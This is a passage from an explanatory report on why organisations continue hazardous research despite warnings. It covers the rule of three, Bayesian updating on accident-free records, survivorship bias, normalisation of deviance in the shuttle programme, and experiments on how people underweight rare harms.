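# Why organisations persist with hazardous research when failures are rare and intermittent

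## Why a dangerous programme can look safe for years

In this report, a hazardous programme is organised work that does no harm in most years but could do severe harm, sometimes to a great many people. Examples include growing dangerous viruses in laboratories, launching crews on rockets, and training AI systems whose behaviour their developers cannot fully predict. When such a programme ends in disaster, investigators tend to find warnings going back years, and people ask why nobody stopped the work. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have studied that question since the 1970s, and recklessness seems to explain less than most people would guess.

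If a laboratory had a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, whatever happened the year before, a researcher who worked there for ten years would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never seeing one. Over a thirty-year career, the chance would still be 74%. If a country had twenty such laboratories, it would average one serious accident every five years, and the chance of a decade without one at any of them would be only about 13%.

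An official who keeps the national count sees a serious accident every few years, while staff at about eighteen of the twenty laboratories see none in a decade. Neither is mistaken. But the decision to continue, or to try a slightly bolder experiment next year, belongs mostly to the people at the bench and their managers, and most of them have seen ten years without a serious accident. The example gives the risk as 1%, but in a real laboratory nobody knows the figure. How, then, could they find out that their work is too dangerous before it hurts someone? And why do real organisations so often continue even when they have more evidence than an accident-free record?

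The same laboratory can illustrate the basic terms. A hazard is anything that can cause the harm, such as a freezer full of virus samples. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same freezer poses a greater risk unlocked than locked. A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but by chance did not, such as a researcher tearing a glove while handling a sample but having no cut on the skin underneath. A precursor is a fault or partial failure of the kind that comes before an accident. An extractor fan running at half speed is a precursor even if nobody comes close to infection that day. The safety margin is the distance between normal working conditions and those in which the system fails. On most days a laboratory with a thin margin produces the same results as one with a thick margin, which is a large part of why a dangerous programme can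 look safe.

### What sets research apart from routine operation

Organisations that do hazardous research can acquire a false sense of safety more easily than airlines or waterworks, partly because they lack an operating record. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little operating experience with it to readily judge its risks and benefits from that experience. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental in this sense. Nuclear power is a mixed case because by 2015 engineers had more than fifty years' experience of it, which is a substantial record for running reactors but a very short one for storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

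When failures are rare, tests only partly fill the gap in evidence. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing's engineers had tested for this kind of wear by pressurising and depressurising a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, and had found no major cracks. But they had used a new, properly bonded section in a dry laboratory. The aircraft that failed was nineteen years old and had flown in warm sea air, and salt water had seeped between its imperfectly bonded metal sheets. Tiny cracks around the rivets joined into one too long for the fuselage's crack-stopping straps to contain.

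Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that results from a belief people had good reason to hold but that turned out to be false. If Downer is right, such accidents should be more common the further a design departs from past experience. The official investigators pointed to deficient maintenance at the airline, and Downer allows that others may read the case differently. Still, the material was aluminium, which had been studied and used for decades, and a team working with a new virus strain or a new kind of engine has far less research and experience to draw on.

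Researchers also keep changing the designs they are learning about, and each new design makes the record of the old one a little less relevant. Makers of civil aircraft adopted composite materials very slowly because giving up aluminium meant giving up most of what they knew about how an airframe ages. A research programme cannot be that conservative, because its funders are paying for novelty.

Finding the limits is also part of the work, so a crack that would be a fault to mend in a water main may be what a test team was looking for. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes how this happened in the Space Shuttle programme. The shuttle had no precedent, and NASA, the American space agency, meant to reuse it. Engineers expected technical problems, and they expected every returning shuttle to need some repair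 before it flew again, so damage to a component did not stand out as a sign that something was wrong.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same conditions exist at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but most of the AI companies are no more than about a decade old. They write their safety standards while they release their products, so existing industry practice tends to become the standard.

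### The amoral calculator and the sincere believer

People who read about a disaster usually assume, more simply, that somebody knew the danger and accepted it for gain. Scholars call such a person an amoral calculator, a term Vaughan takes from Kagan and Scholz (1984). Under pressure from competitors, the calculator breaks a safety rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, allowing for the chance of delaying or escaping that penalty. The model can cover research institutes and government agencies as well as companies, because they compete for money and prestige.

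Some people do weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct before committing it. In the Ford Pinto case, documents showed that executives had compared the cost of redesigning the car with a figure for the lives that would be lost without the redesign. In a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment, executives said they had known they were breaking the law. But Vaughan also cites a review by Grabosky of seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies, in which only two showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. These cases are not strong evidence of how common such calculation is, because researchers have rarely been able to watch people make these decisions and have had to rely on what participants said later.

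The best-documented test is the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission found schedule pressure and what looked like broken rules. Vaughan expected to study misconduct, and recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report seemed to show managers who "threw caution to the wind." Research in an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors led Vaughan to a different verdict, "mistake, not misconduct." The actions the commission listed as violations had conformed to NASA's own rules. The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers argued against flying in the cold, but all except one left the discussion expecting further damage to the boosters and no catastrophe.

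On Vaughan's account, schedule pressure still did harm, because it shaped what seemed reasonable to engineers and managers well before anyone weighed risks against benefits. The distinction between knowingly taking a risk and sincerely believing the work is safe is therefore less sharp than it seems. A manager whose career depends on a launch may honestly come to believe that it is safe.

The distinction matters most for remedies. A heavier fine can deter a manager who suspects that an accident is coming and means to profit in the meantime. It does much less to deter a manager who expects no accident, and therefore no fine. We cannot tell from one case, however well documented, how many hazardous programmes each kind of manager runs. The case does show that a programme can reach disaster while its staff follow the rules and believe in the work, so any explanation that depends on bad faith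 will miss such programmes.

### From Turner to Dekker

Until the late 1970s, almost everyone who studied the causes of technological disasters was an engineer. The British sociologist Barry Turner changed that with *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), a study of the public inquiries into three disasters, and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Turner called what the inquiries had uncovered "failures of foresight." Warnings had existed for years, and the organisations could in principle have acted on them.

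Turner divided disasters into stages. At first, everyone regards the situation as normal, and precautions match the accepted beliefs about the dangers. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A trigger then exposes the gap in the defences, the disaster unfolds, and after the rescue people revise their beliefs. *Barry Turner* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) sets out Turner's reasons why people miss the warning events during incubation. People hold rigid assumptions, or attend to a lesser problem that hides the greater one, and they dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions go out of date, and people stop following them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. Turner also saw that "large-scale disasters need time, resources and organization if they are to occur."

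People may also notice a danger and carry on. The space shuttle's engineers had seen the damage to its boosters, measured it and reported it to their superiors, but they kept recommending launch. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explained this as the "normalisation of deviance", in which a departure from a safety standard comes to count as normal because no disaster follows. The book also changed what researchers studied. Earlier work had concentrated on the meeting the night before the launch, as Roberto recounts in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (2008), while Vaughan examined years of decisions, each of which had looked sensible when people made it.

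Sidney Dekker, a researcher on aviation safety, offers the explanation that depends least on any single bad choice, most fully in the book *Drift into Failure* (2011). An earlier paper, *Why we need new accident models*, already contains the main idea. It follows the maintenance of one part, the jackscrew that moves the horizontal tail of an MD-80 airliner. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the jackscrew on that family of aircraft every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. From 1996 the rule was every eight months, which at Alaska Airlines came to about 2,550 hours. In 2000 the assembly failed on Alaska Airlines Flight 261, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. At each step the savings in time and money were easy to measure, but nobody could measure how much safety margin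 had been lost, and every safe landing seemed to confirm that the last extension had been fine.

Ordinary bad maintenance probably contributed to that crash alongside drift, since the jackscrew recovered from the sea floor showed no sign of adequate greasing even at the last scheduled service. But the airline did begin with a manufacturer's figure, and someone could have compared 2,550 with 300. An experimental programme often has no such figure to use for comparison.

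The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose normal accident theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly linked systems, identified a weakness in this research. Accident investigators study the systems that failed and seldom look at similar ones that did not. If organisations that never have a disaster also ignore outsiders and stretch their maintenance intervals, then those habits do not distinguish the dangerous ones. Downer goes further, arguing that before an accident there may be nothing to distinguish a warning from the ordinary irregularities of a working machine. That claim fits Aloha 243 better than *Challenger*, for which it is too strong, because investigators later plotted the existing flight records and found a clear link between cold and damage.

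### Four kinds of explanation, and the case for carrying on

There are four kinds of explanation, and most real cases involve more than one. The most basic is weak evidence. In the invented laboratory, nobody is biased, greedy or badly managed, yet most of the staff see nothing wrong for ten years. The second is biased learning, in which people treat the quiet years as stronger evidence of safety than they are. The third is organisational process, in which colleagues reinterpret bad news or it stalls before reaching someone who could stop the work. The fourth is incentives, since those who decide to continue usually gain from continuing and may bear little of the harm if the work goes wrong.

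All four can be present in a programme that should continue. Engineers work with imperfect information all the time, and Downer points out that if people had to wait until everyone agreed and all the facts were in, they would never fly. Modern airliners are very reliable partly because their makers learned from hundreds of crashes that no laboratory test would have predicted. Van de Poel reaches a similar position from David Collingridge's control dilemma. While a technology is new enough to change easily, nobody knows what it will do, and by the time they know, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. One response is to introduce the technology gradually, watch for harm, and correct the design as harm appears.

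That advice assumes that mistakes will be survivable and will be noticed in time to correct them. The philosopher Karl Popper, an early advocate of the approach, had in mind experiments confined to a limited part of society. Two de Havilland Comets crashed in the first four months of 1954 before investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue at the corners of the aircraft's square windows, and aircraft have had rounded windows since. An escaped virus would not stay within a limited part of society while researchers worked out what had gone wrong, so the prospect of learning from mistakes is not enough to justify continuing programmes of that kind.

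## What a run without accidents does and does not show

A researcher who has worked for ten years without a serious accident has learned something about the risk, and statisticians can work out how much, but it is much less than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose every launch of a rocket carries the same unknown chance p of disaster, and no launch affects the next. The chance of n launches in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly if p is large. To find the highest risk that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

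(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 6%, but cannot rule out a lower one. The rule works best for runs of more than about 30 operations. For shorter runs, the full equation gives a slightly lower upper limit.

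The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster. For n = 24 the equation gives an upper limit of 11.7%, so the flight record alone was compatible with any accident rate from almost zero to about one flight in nine. To support a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 in the same way, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without an accident, or one a day for more than 800 years.

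The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the *Challenger* commission's report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A NASA director later told the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the old official estimate was 1 in 10,000, but even that estimate would have taken 30,000 flights without a loss to support.

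The 24 flights could not settle the argument between engineers and managers. A run of 24 flights without an accident had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right, and was almost certain if the managers were. The run was only 1.3 times as likely on the managers' view as on the engineers', so it should hardly change anybody's mind.

Feynman therefore turned to the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He believed that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crews.

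The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At roughly 500 seconds a mission, that is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the faults that engineers already knew about and had not fixed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the engine risk at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

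Even the engineers' estimates now look optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the danger of past flights for NASA, using thirty years of experience and a detailed risk model of the vehicle. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*. If those figures are right, the true risk was close to the highest that the rule of three allowed, and NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights safely. The shuttle programme's manager in 2011 said "there was no way to know at the time." That is fair for the figure of 1 in 9, but less so for the earlier estimate of 1 in 100,000, which the count of rocket failures already made very hard to believe.

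### From a ceiling to a probability

The 12% is an upper limit, but anyone deciding on the 25th flight needs a probability for that flight. Bayes' theorem gives one by combining the flight record with what people believed before the first flight. Suppose, for simplicity, that a new rocket has either a dangerous design that fails on 2% of flights or a safer one that fails on 0.1%, and that engineers initially think the two are equally likely. The risk of the first flight is then the average of the two failure rates, 1.05%.

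A dangerous design has a 61.6% chance of producing 24 clean flights (0.98²⁴), and a safer design has a 97.6% chance (0.999²⁴). If the two were equally likely at the start, the probability that the design is dangerous after those flights is 0.616 / (0.616 + 0.976), or about 39%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| What has happened so far | Probability that the design is dangerous | Risk of the next flight |
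|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 1.05% |
| 24 clean flights | 39% | 0.83% |
| 100 clean flights | 13% | 0.34% |
| 24 clean flights, then an accident | 93% | 1.86% |

Twenty-four successful flights lower the estimated risk of the next flight by about a fifth. One accident more than doubles it, because a dangerous design is twenty times as likely as a safer one to crash on any given flight but almost equally likely to land safely. In a field where accidents are rare, nearly all the observations people can learn from are successes, which are weaker evidence than accidents.

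When the evidence is this weak, people's conclusions depend mostly on their starting beliefs. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the design is dangerous is still 85% sure after 24 flights without an accident, while someone who starts at 10% drops to about 7%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same flights, yet they disagree almost as much as before. The disagreement between engineers and managers at NASA could therefore last through five years of launches without anyone being stupid or dishonest.

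Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, advise against starting from a belief that expresses complete ignorance, partly because different ways of expressing ignorance give different answers. After 24 clean flights, one standard choice puts the risk of failure on the next flight at 3.8% and another puts it at 2%. They also warn against treating the 95% ceiling as the risk itself out of caution. A manager who did so might reject a new rocket with 24 clean flights because it could fail 12% of the time, and keep an old one that is known to fail 5% of the time and is probably worse. Winkler and his colleagues would rather people state what they know, including what they know from similar machines, and then act on the whole range of risks that remain plausible. Feynman's use of the earlier rocket flights is a good example.

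### When the next trial is not like the last

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that its operating conditions stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure. All three assumptions tend to fail in research, and testing has severe limits even when they hold.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines a common requirement for airliners, that a critical system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for t hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another t. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, a tester would first have to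 watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testers who conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a program will probably last a million must essentially have believed so before they began.

Developers also change the program during testing. In test data from one command and control system, they repaired each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average interval they could then expect between failures, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one. Hours without failure before the repair are then poor evidence about the repaired program, and the only sure way to trust the repair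 is to run the program for a long time again.

According to Hamlin, the space shuttle's risk fell in steps. Engineers often expect risk to fall steadily as they learn from each flight, but the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It dropped substantially only after the two fatal accidents, and it could also rise when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

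A safety record is weaker evidence when operating conditions change, even if the design stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure a program's reliability in one setting and predict it in another. The shuttle's engines had mostly run at 104% of their rated power, but NASA planned to run them at 109% to lift heavier payloads. Feynman reported that data on the materials suggested turbine blades would crack in about half the time at the higher power. Engineers therefore could not simply count flights at 104% as evidence that flying at 109% was safe. *Challenger*'s last launch also took place in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch.

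Unnoticed failures are easier to include in the formula. If people detect only a fraction d of accidents, the ceiling rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). For a laboratory with 300 months without a recorded accident, the ceiling is 1% a month if it would detect every infection, and 4% if it would detect only one in four. Laboratories seldom know d, and better detection usually makes their record look worse.

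An organisation can appeal instead to its own past successes. Suppose a company has built ten systems by the same method and all ten met their safety targets. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini would estimate the chance that the next one succeeds as (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes. That gives 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software. Combining a good company record with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

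Their most practical suggestion is to design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on a claim nobody can check. British nuclear guidelines told designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it, however good it appeared, and to provide separate protection. Engineers can test a claim of 1 in 10,000, though supporting it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

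### When carrying on is reasonable

Feynman compared reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, in which a safe first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison suits people who already know the risk, because a player who knows that one of the six chambers is loaded, and spins the cylinder each time, learns nothing from surviving. But if the player does not know whether the gun is loaded, each click is slight evidence that it is not. People who run a new technology usually don't know the risk either, so they should grow more confident as time passes without an accident. They still have to decide how confident they need to be before they carry on.

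*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) models this with a firm that can use either an old machine, which costs s a year, or a new one, which may be good or bad. In the simplest version of the model, a good machine costs nothing and never breaks down. A bad one breaks down at random, λ times a year on average, and each breakdown costs h. If the firm knew the new machine was bad, it would go back to the old one, because breakdowns would cost λh a year on average, which is more than s. The firm does not know, so it starts with some probability p that the new machine is bad and lowers p a little for each day without a breakdown. The first breakdown proves that the machine is bad, and the firm returns to the old one permanently.

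Keller and Rady's real example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than the nickel–cadmium batteries airliners had used. After a series of suspected lithium-ion battery fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

To find out whether the new machine is worth trying, the firm compares its expected cost with s. Money spent later counts for less, at an interest rate r, and on average this reduces costs that start at the first breakdown by a factor of λ/(r + λ). At that moment the firm pays h, which is equivalent to paying rh every year from then on, and it also starts paying s a year for the old machine. The expected yearly cost of trying the new machine is therefore p × λ/(r + λ) × (rh + s). This is less than s as long as p is below

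p* = (r + λ)s / [(rh + s)λ]

Suppose, using invented figures, that the old machine costs £1 million a year, a bad new machine breaks down once a decade at a cost of £50 million, and the interest rate is 5%. Then p* is about 43%, so the firm should try the new machine even if it thinks there is a 40% chance that it is bad. If the firm considered only the coming year's expected costs, it would refuse at anything above 20%. The threshold p* is higher because the firm can switch back after one breakdown. If the firm starts at 40% and has no breakdowns for ten years, it should then put the chance that the machine is bad at just under 20%.

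This is a serious argument for persistence. The firm is right to start, to become more optimistic, and to continue until something breaks. In a fuller version of the model, where good machines sometimes fail too, it can be right to continue even after a breakdown.

The highest acceptable p falls from 43% to 20% if the firm cannot stop the losses once they begin. After the first breakdown, they would continue at the same rate even if the firm went back to the old machine, as they might if a virus escaped and established itself in the population. A firm that puts p at 40% should therefore not start. But if it starts anyway and has ten years without a breakdown, its estimate drops just below 20%, and the same calculation favours continuing. So a good argument for continuing a programme today does not show that starting it was right.

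Permanent losses also tend to be large. If each breakdown cost £5 billion, the highest acceptable p would be 0.2%, and a firm that began at 40% would need about 58 quiet years to reach that level. Throughout those years, it would be running the risk it was trying to rule out.

In Keller and Rady's model, the firm that takes the risk pays for the breakdown. If outsiders paid half of the £50 million, the firm would tolerate a 67% chance that its machine was bad, even with the option of switching back. If outsiders paid nine tenths, a bad machine would cost the firm only £500,000 a year on average, half the cost of the old one. The firm would then keep running a machine it knew to be bad, even though this was the wrong choice for everyone else.

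Persistence also becomes more attractive when more firms are in the field, because each can learn from the others' breakdowns. With the original figures, five firms that shared their results and minimised their joint costs would accept a 73% chance that the machine was bad, since a breakdown at one would warn the other four. That reasoning works for aircraft batteries but not for laboratories whose first accident could start a pandemic, because five laboratories working at once would have five chances of starting one.

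### Records that only survivors can read

A record can also look clean because the laboratories that had accidents have closed. Suppose 100 laboratories open, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and any serious accident closes the laboratory permanently. After thirty years, about 74 are still open. An inspector who visits them will find more than 2,200 laboratory-years without a serious accident, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of 0.14% a year, about a seventh of the true risk. The estimate is too low because the inspector counted only the laboratories that are still open instead of all those that opened.

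Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that humanity makes a similar mistake about its own past. They imagine a huge volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving any human survivors. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This gap grows as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for an event nobody could survive, we should have no confidence in the historical record.

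Ćirković and colleagues apply this to the worry that a particle collider might set off a change in the vacuum of space that would destroy the Earth. Hut and Rees answered that worry in 1983 by pointing out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years, and both were still there. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed anything else. They prefer an argument by Tegmark and Bostrom based on when planets form. If such disasters were frequent, observers would probably find themselves on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the rate of such disasters was below one in a billion per year.

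Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence that the danger is low. A Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance, and could have seen it destroyed, may reasonably conclude from its long survival that eruptions are rare or mild. People on Earth know the same facts about its past, and Thomas sees no reason why living there should lead them to a different conclusion.

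The factor of 5.5 applies when people already know the chance of an eruption. If that chance is 50%, they should expect survivors to find fewer eruptions in their past than it implies. Usually, though, people know how many eruptions there have been and want to work out the chance. The fact that none of those eruptions killed everyone is then evidence of how deadly eruptions are, but adds no information about how often they happen. Thomas seems to be right about this, because Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters gives the same result. For any fixed deadliness, the disaster rate that best fits the record is the observed rate. Thomas accepts that the inspector's kind of mistake is real, and so is that of someone who studies heart disease by interviewing only people who have reached 100. The remaining dispute, which philosophers have not settled, is over whether people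 may count their own existence as evidence.

If the rule of three can be applied to human survival, our roughly 200,000 years of existence put the risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 a year. But that record covers only hazards that were present throughout, such as asteroids and volcanoes. For a hazard that people created thirty years ago, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 10% a year.

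## How people learn from harm that rarely comes

Applying the rule of three means counting every trial and giving each the same weight. People at work judge danger more loosely, mostly from what they remember happening. Psychologists call a choice a "decision from experience" if it is based on outcomes the person has seen, and a "decision from description" if it is based on stated outcomes and probabilities.

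Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, illustrate the difference with a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up learn that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children, probably without ever seeing a seizure follow, so the parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine. The doctor's calm is harmless in this case, but in a hazardous programme the same calm could keep people doing work they would refuse if they had only read the odds.

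### Two unmarked buttons

In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) studied people who could learn only from the results of their own choices. According to *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009), 48 people each chose between two unmarked on-screen buttons 400 times. One button always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points on 80% of presses and nothing on the rest, so it was worth slightly more on average. People chose the riskier button 63% of the time. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same odds in words in the 1970s, only 20% of people took the gamble.

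Another of their problems more closely resembles a hazardous programme. One button always lost 3 points, while the other usually lost nothing but lost 32 points on one press in ten. People chose the second button 60% of the time, even though it lost more on average (3.2 points per press).

Barron and Erev's participants, unlike Kahneman and Tversky's, learned from experience and chose repeatedly. Hertwig and colleagues separated these two differences. Half of their 100 students read the odds, while the other half pressed the buttons as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, and then made a single choice for real money. The pattern is clearest in three of the six problems.

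| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Win 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of 32 | 48% | 20% |

Sampling made people less willing to gamble when the rare event was a prize, so it did not simply make them bolder. In each case they chose as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted.

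The effect looks smaller across the whole field. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On the measure closest to the one used in the 2004 experiment, the average gap between the two kinds of decision was 9.7 percentage points, compared with 36 in that experiment. When people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the event became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap almost disappeared on that measure, though a second measure still showed a reduced gap.

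### Events people miss and events they discount

Much of the gap arises because small samples often miss rare events. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' study typically pressed the buttons 15 times in all, or about seven times per button. An event that happens on one press in ten has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. A 1-in-100 event has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 trials. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a 1-in-10 gamble, about 392 will see the event less than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often.

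These chance differences in sampling strongly affected the students' choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its true rate took the gamble, compared with only six of the 13 who had seen it at least that often.

The other cause is that people give more weight to the last few outcomes they see. The second half of each student's sample predicted the final choice 75% of the time, and the first half only 59%. Even people who have seen a rare event therefore give it less weight, because it is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes. Wulff and colleagues found this reliance on recent outcomes only in studies where participants decided when to stop sampling, and not in those where the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

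Researchers still disagree about how much of the description-experience gap remains once people have seen the event at its true frequency. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in trials where the sample happened to match the real odds closely. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) tested four possible causes in one experiment: unrepresentative samples, dislike of unknown odds, the way people received the information, and memory. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap on their own. People who had seen the rare event at its true rate generally gave it too much weight. If that is right, the main concern in a laboratory is people who have never seen an accident, which is nearly everyone in a field where accidents are rare.

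Asking people how likely an accident is may not reveal how little weight they give it when they act. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 students choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. In the second half, the students also estimated the chance that the large loss would come next. Their average estimate was 27%, though the loss had come up on about 16% of rounds so far, so a manager who surveyed them would have concluded that they were, if anything, too worried. Yet in those same rounds, they chose the gamble 80% of the time.

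A loss briefly made the students more careful. Over the whole experiment, they gambled 77% of the time after a round without the large loss and 56% after a round with it. Yet they thought a large loss was less likely straight after one had occurred. Barron and Yechiam found the same combination outside the laboratory, where people took more care immediately after a suicide bombing but believed the danger had fallen.

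The reaction to a rare harm may also come late. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a pattern that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found in people in 2015. Sensitivity to a rare event falls for about three trials after it happens, then rises to a peak some 12 to 15 trials later before fading. Each trial is one round of a button-pressing game, and nobody knows how many months or years of real work a dozen rounds would correspond to.

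### The hot stove effect

In these button games, people could keep pressing regardless of the outcome. In real work, people often give up an activity that has hurt them, so they learn nothing more about it. Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will not jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the resulting bias the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

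When people try an activity without knowing how good or bad it is, they continue if the first results are good and stop if they are bad. Those who continue get more results, which can correct an impression that was too favourable, but those who stop never learn that their impression was too harsh. Across many people, the mistakes that remain are mostly pessimistic, which produces a general bias against risky and unfamiliar things even if nobody reasons badly. Denrell (2020) points out in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people don't have to stop completely for this to happen, because trying the activity less often is enough.

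Over-optimism corrects itself only if bad results arrive reasonably soon, so learning from experience doesn't always lead to too much caution. Suppose 1,000 teams try a new technique that injures someone in 1 trial out of 50, and each team abandons it after its first injury. After ten trials, about 183 teams have given up. Each has seen one injury in ten trials or fewer, so its own record implies a risk of at least 10%, five or more times the true figure. The other 817 have been lucky enough to see no injuries and are still using the technique. No team's record is close to the true risk of 2%. Even after 50 trials, about 364 teams would still be using the technique without having seen an injury.

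Someone who collected the results of all 1,000 teams would count 183 injuries in about 9,150 trials, which gives the correct rate of 2%. But an observer can easily miss the teams that gave up, like the laboratories that closed, because they have the least reason to talk about the technique at conferences. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias* recounts Denrell's related 2003 argument about companies. Observers see failures less often than successes, and risky methods are over-represented among the most successful firms, so other firms copy those methods.

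Fujikawa's experiment shows how differently people can respond to the same risky choice. He gave 42 students in Kyoto the choice Barron and Erev had used, between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4, and showed them only the results of the button they pressed. On average they chose the gamble 48% of the time, well below Barron and Erev's 63%. Fujikawa argues that the hot stove effect, which puts people off after a few bad results, roughly cancelled the tendency to overlook a rare bad outcome. But five students pressed the risky button more than 360 times out of 400, and eight pressed it fewer than 20 times. Two of those eight never tried it, so bad luck cannot have put them off, but the other six gave up after very little evidence.

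### Irregular rewards and irregular harm

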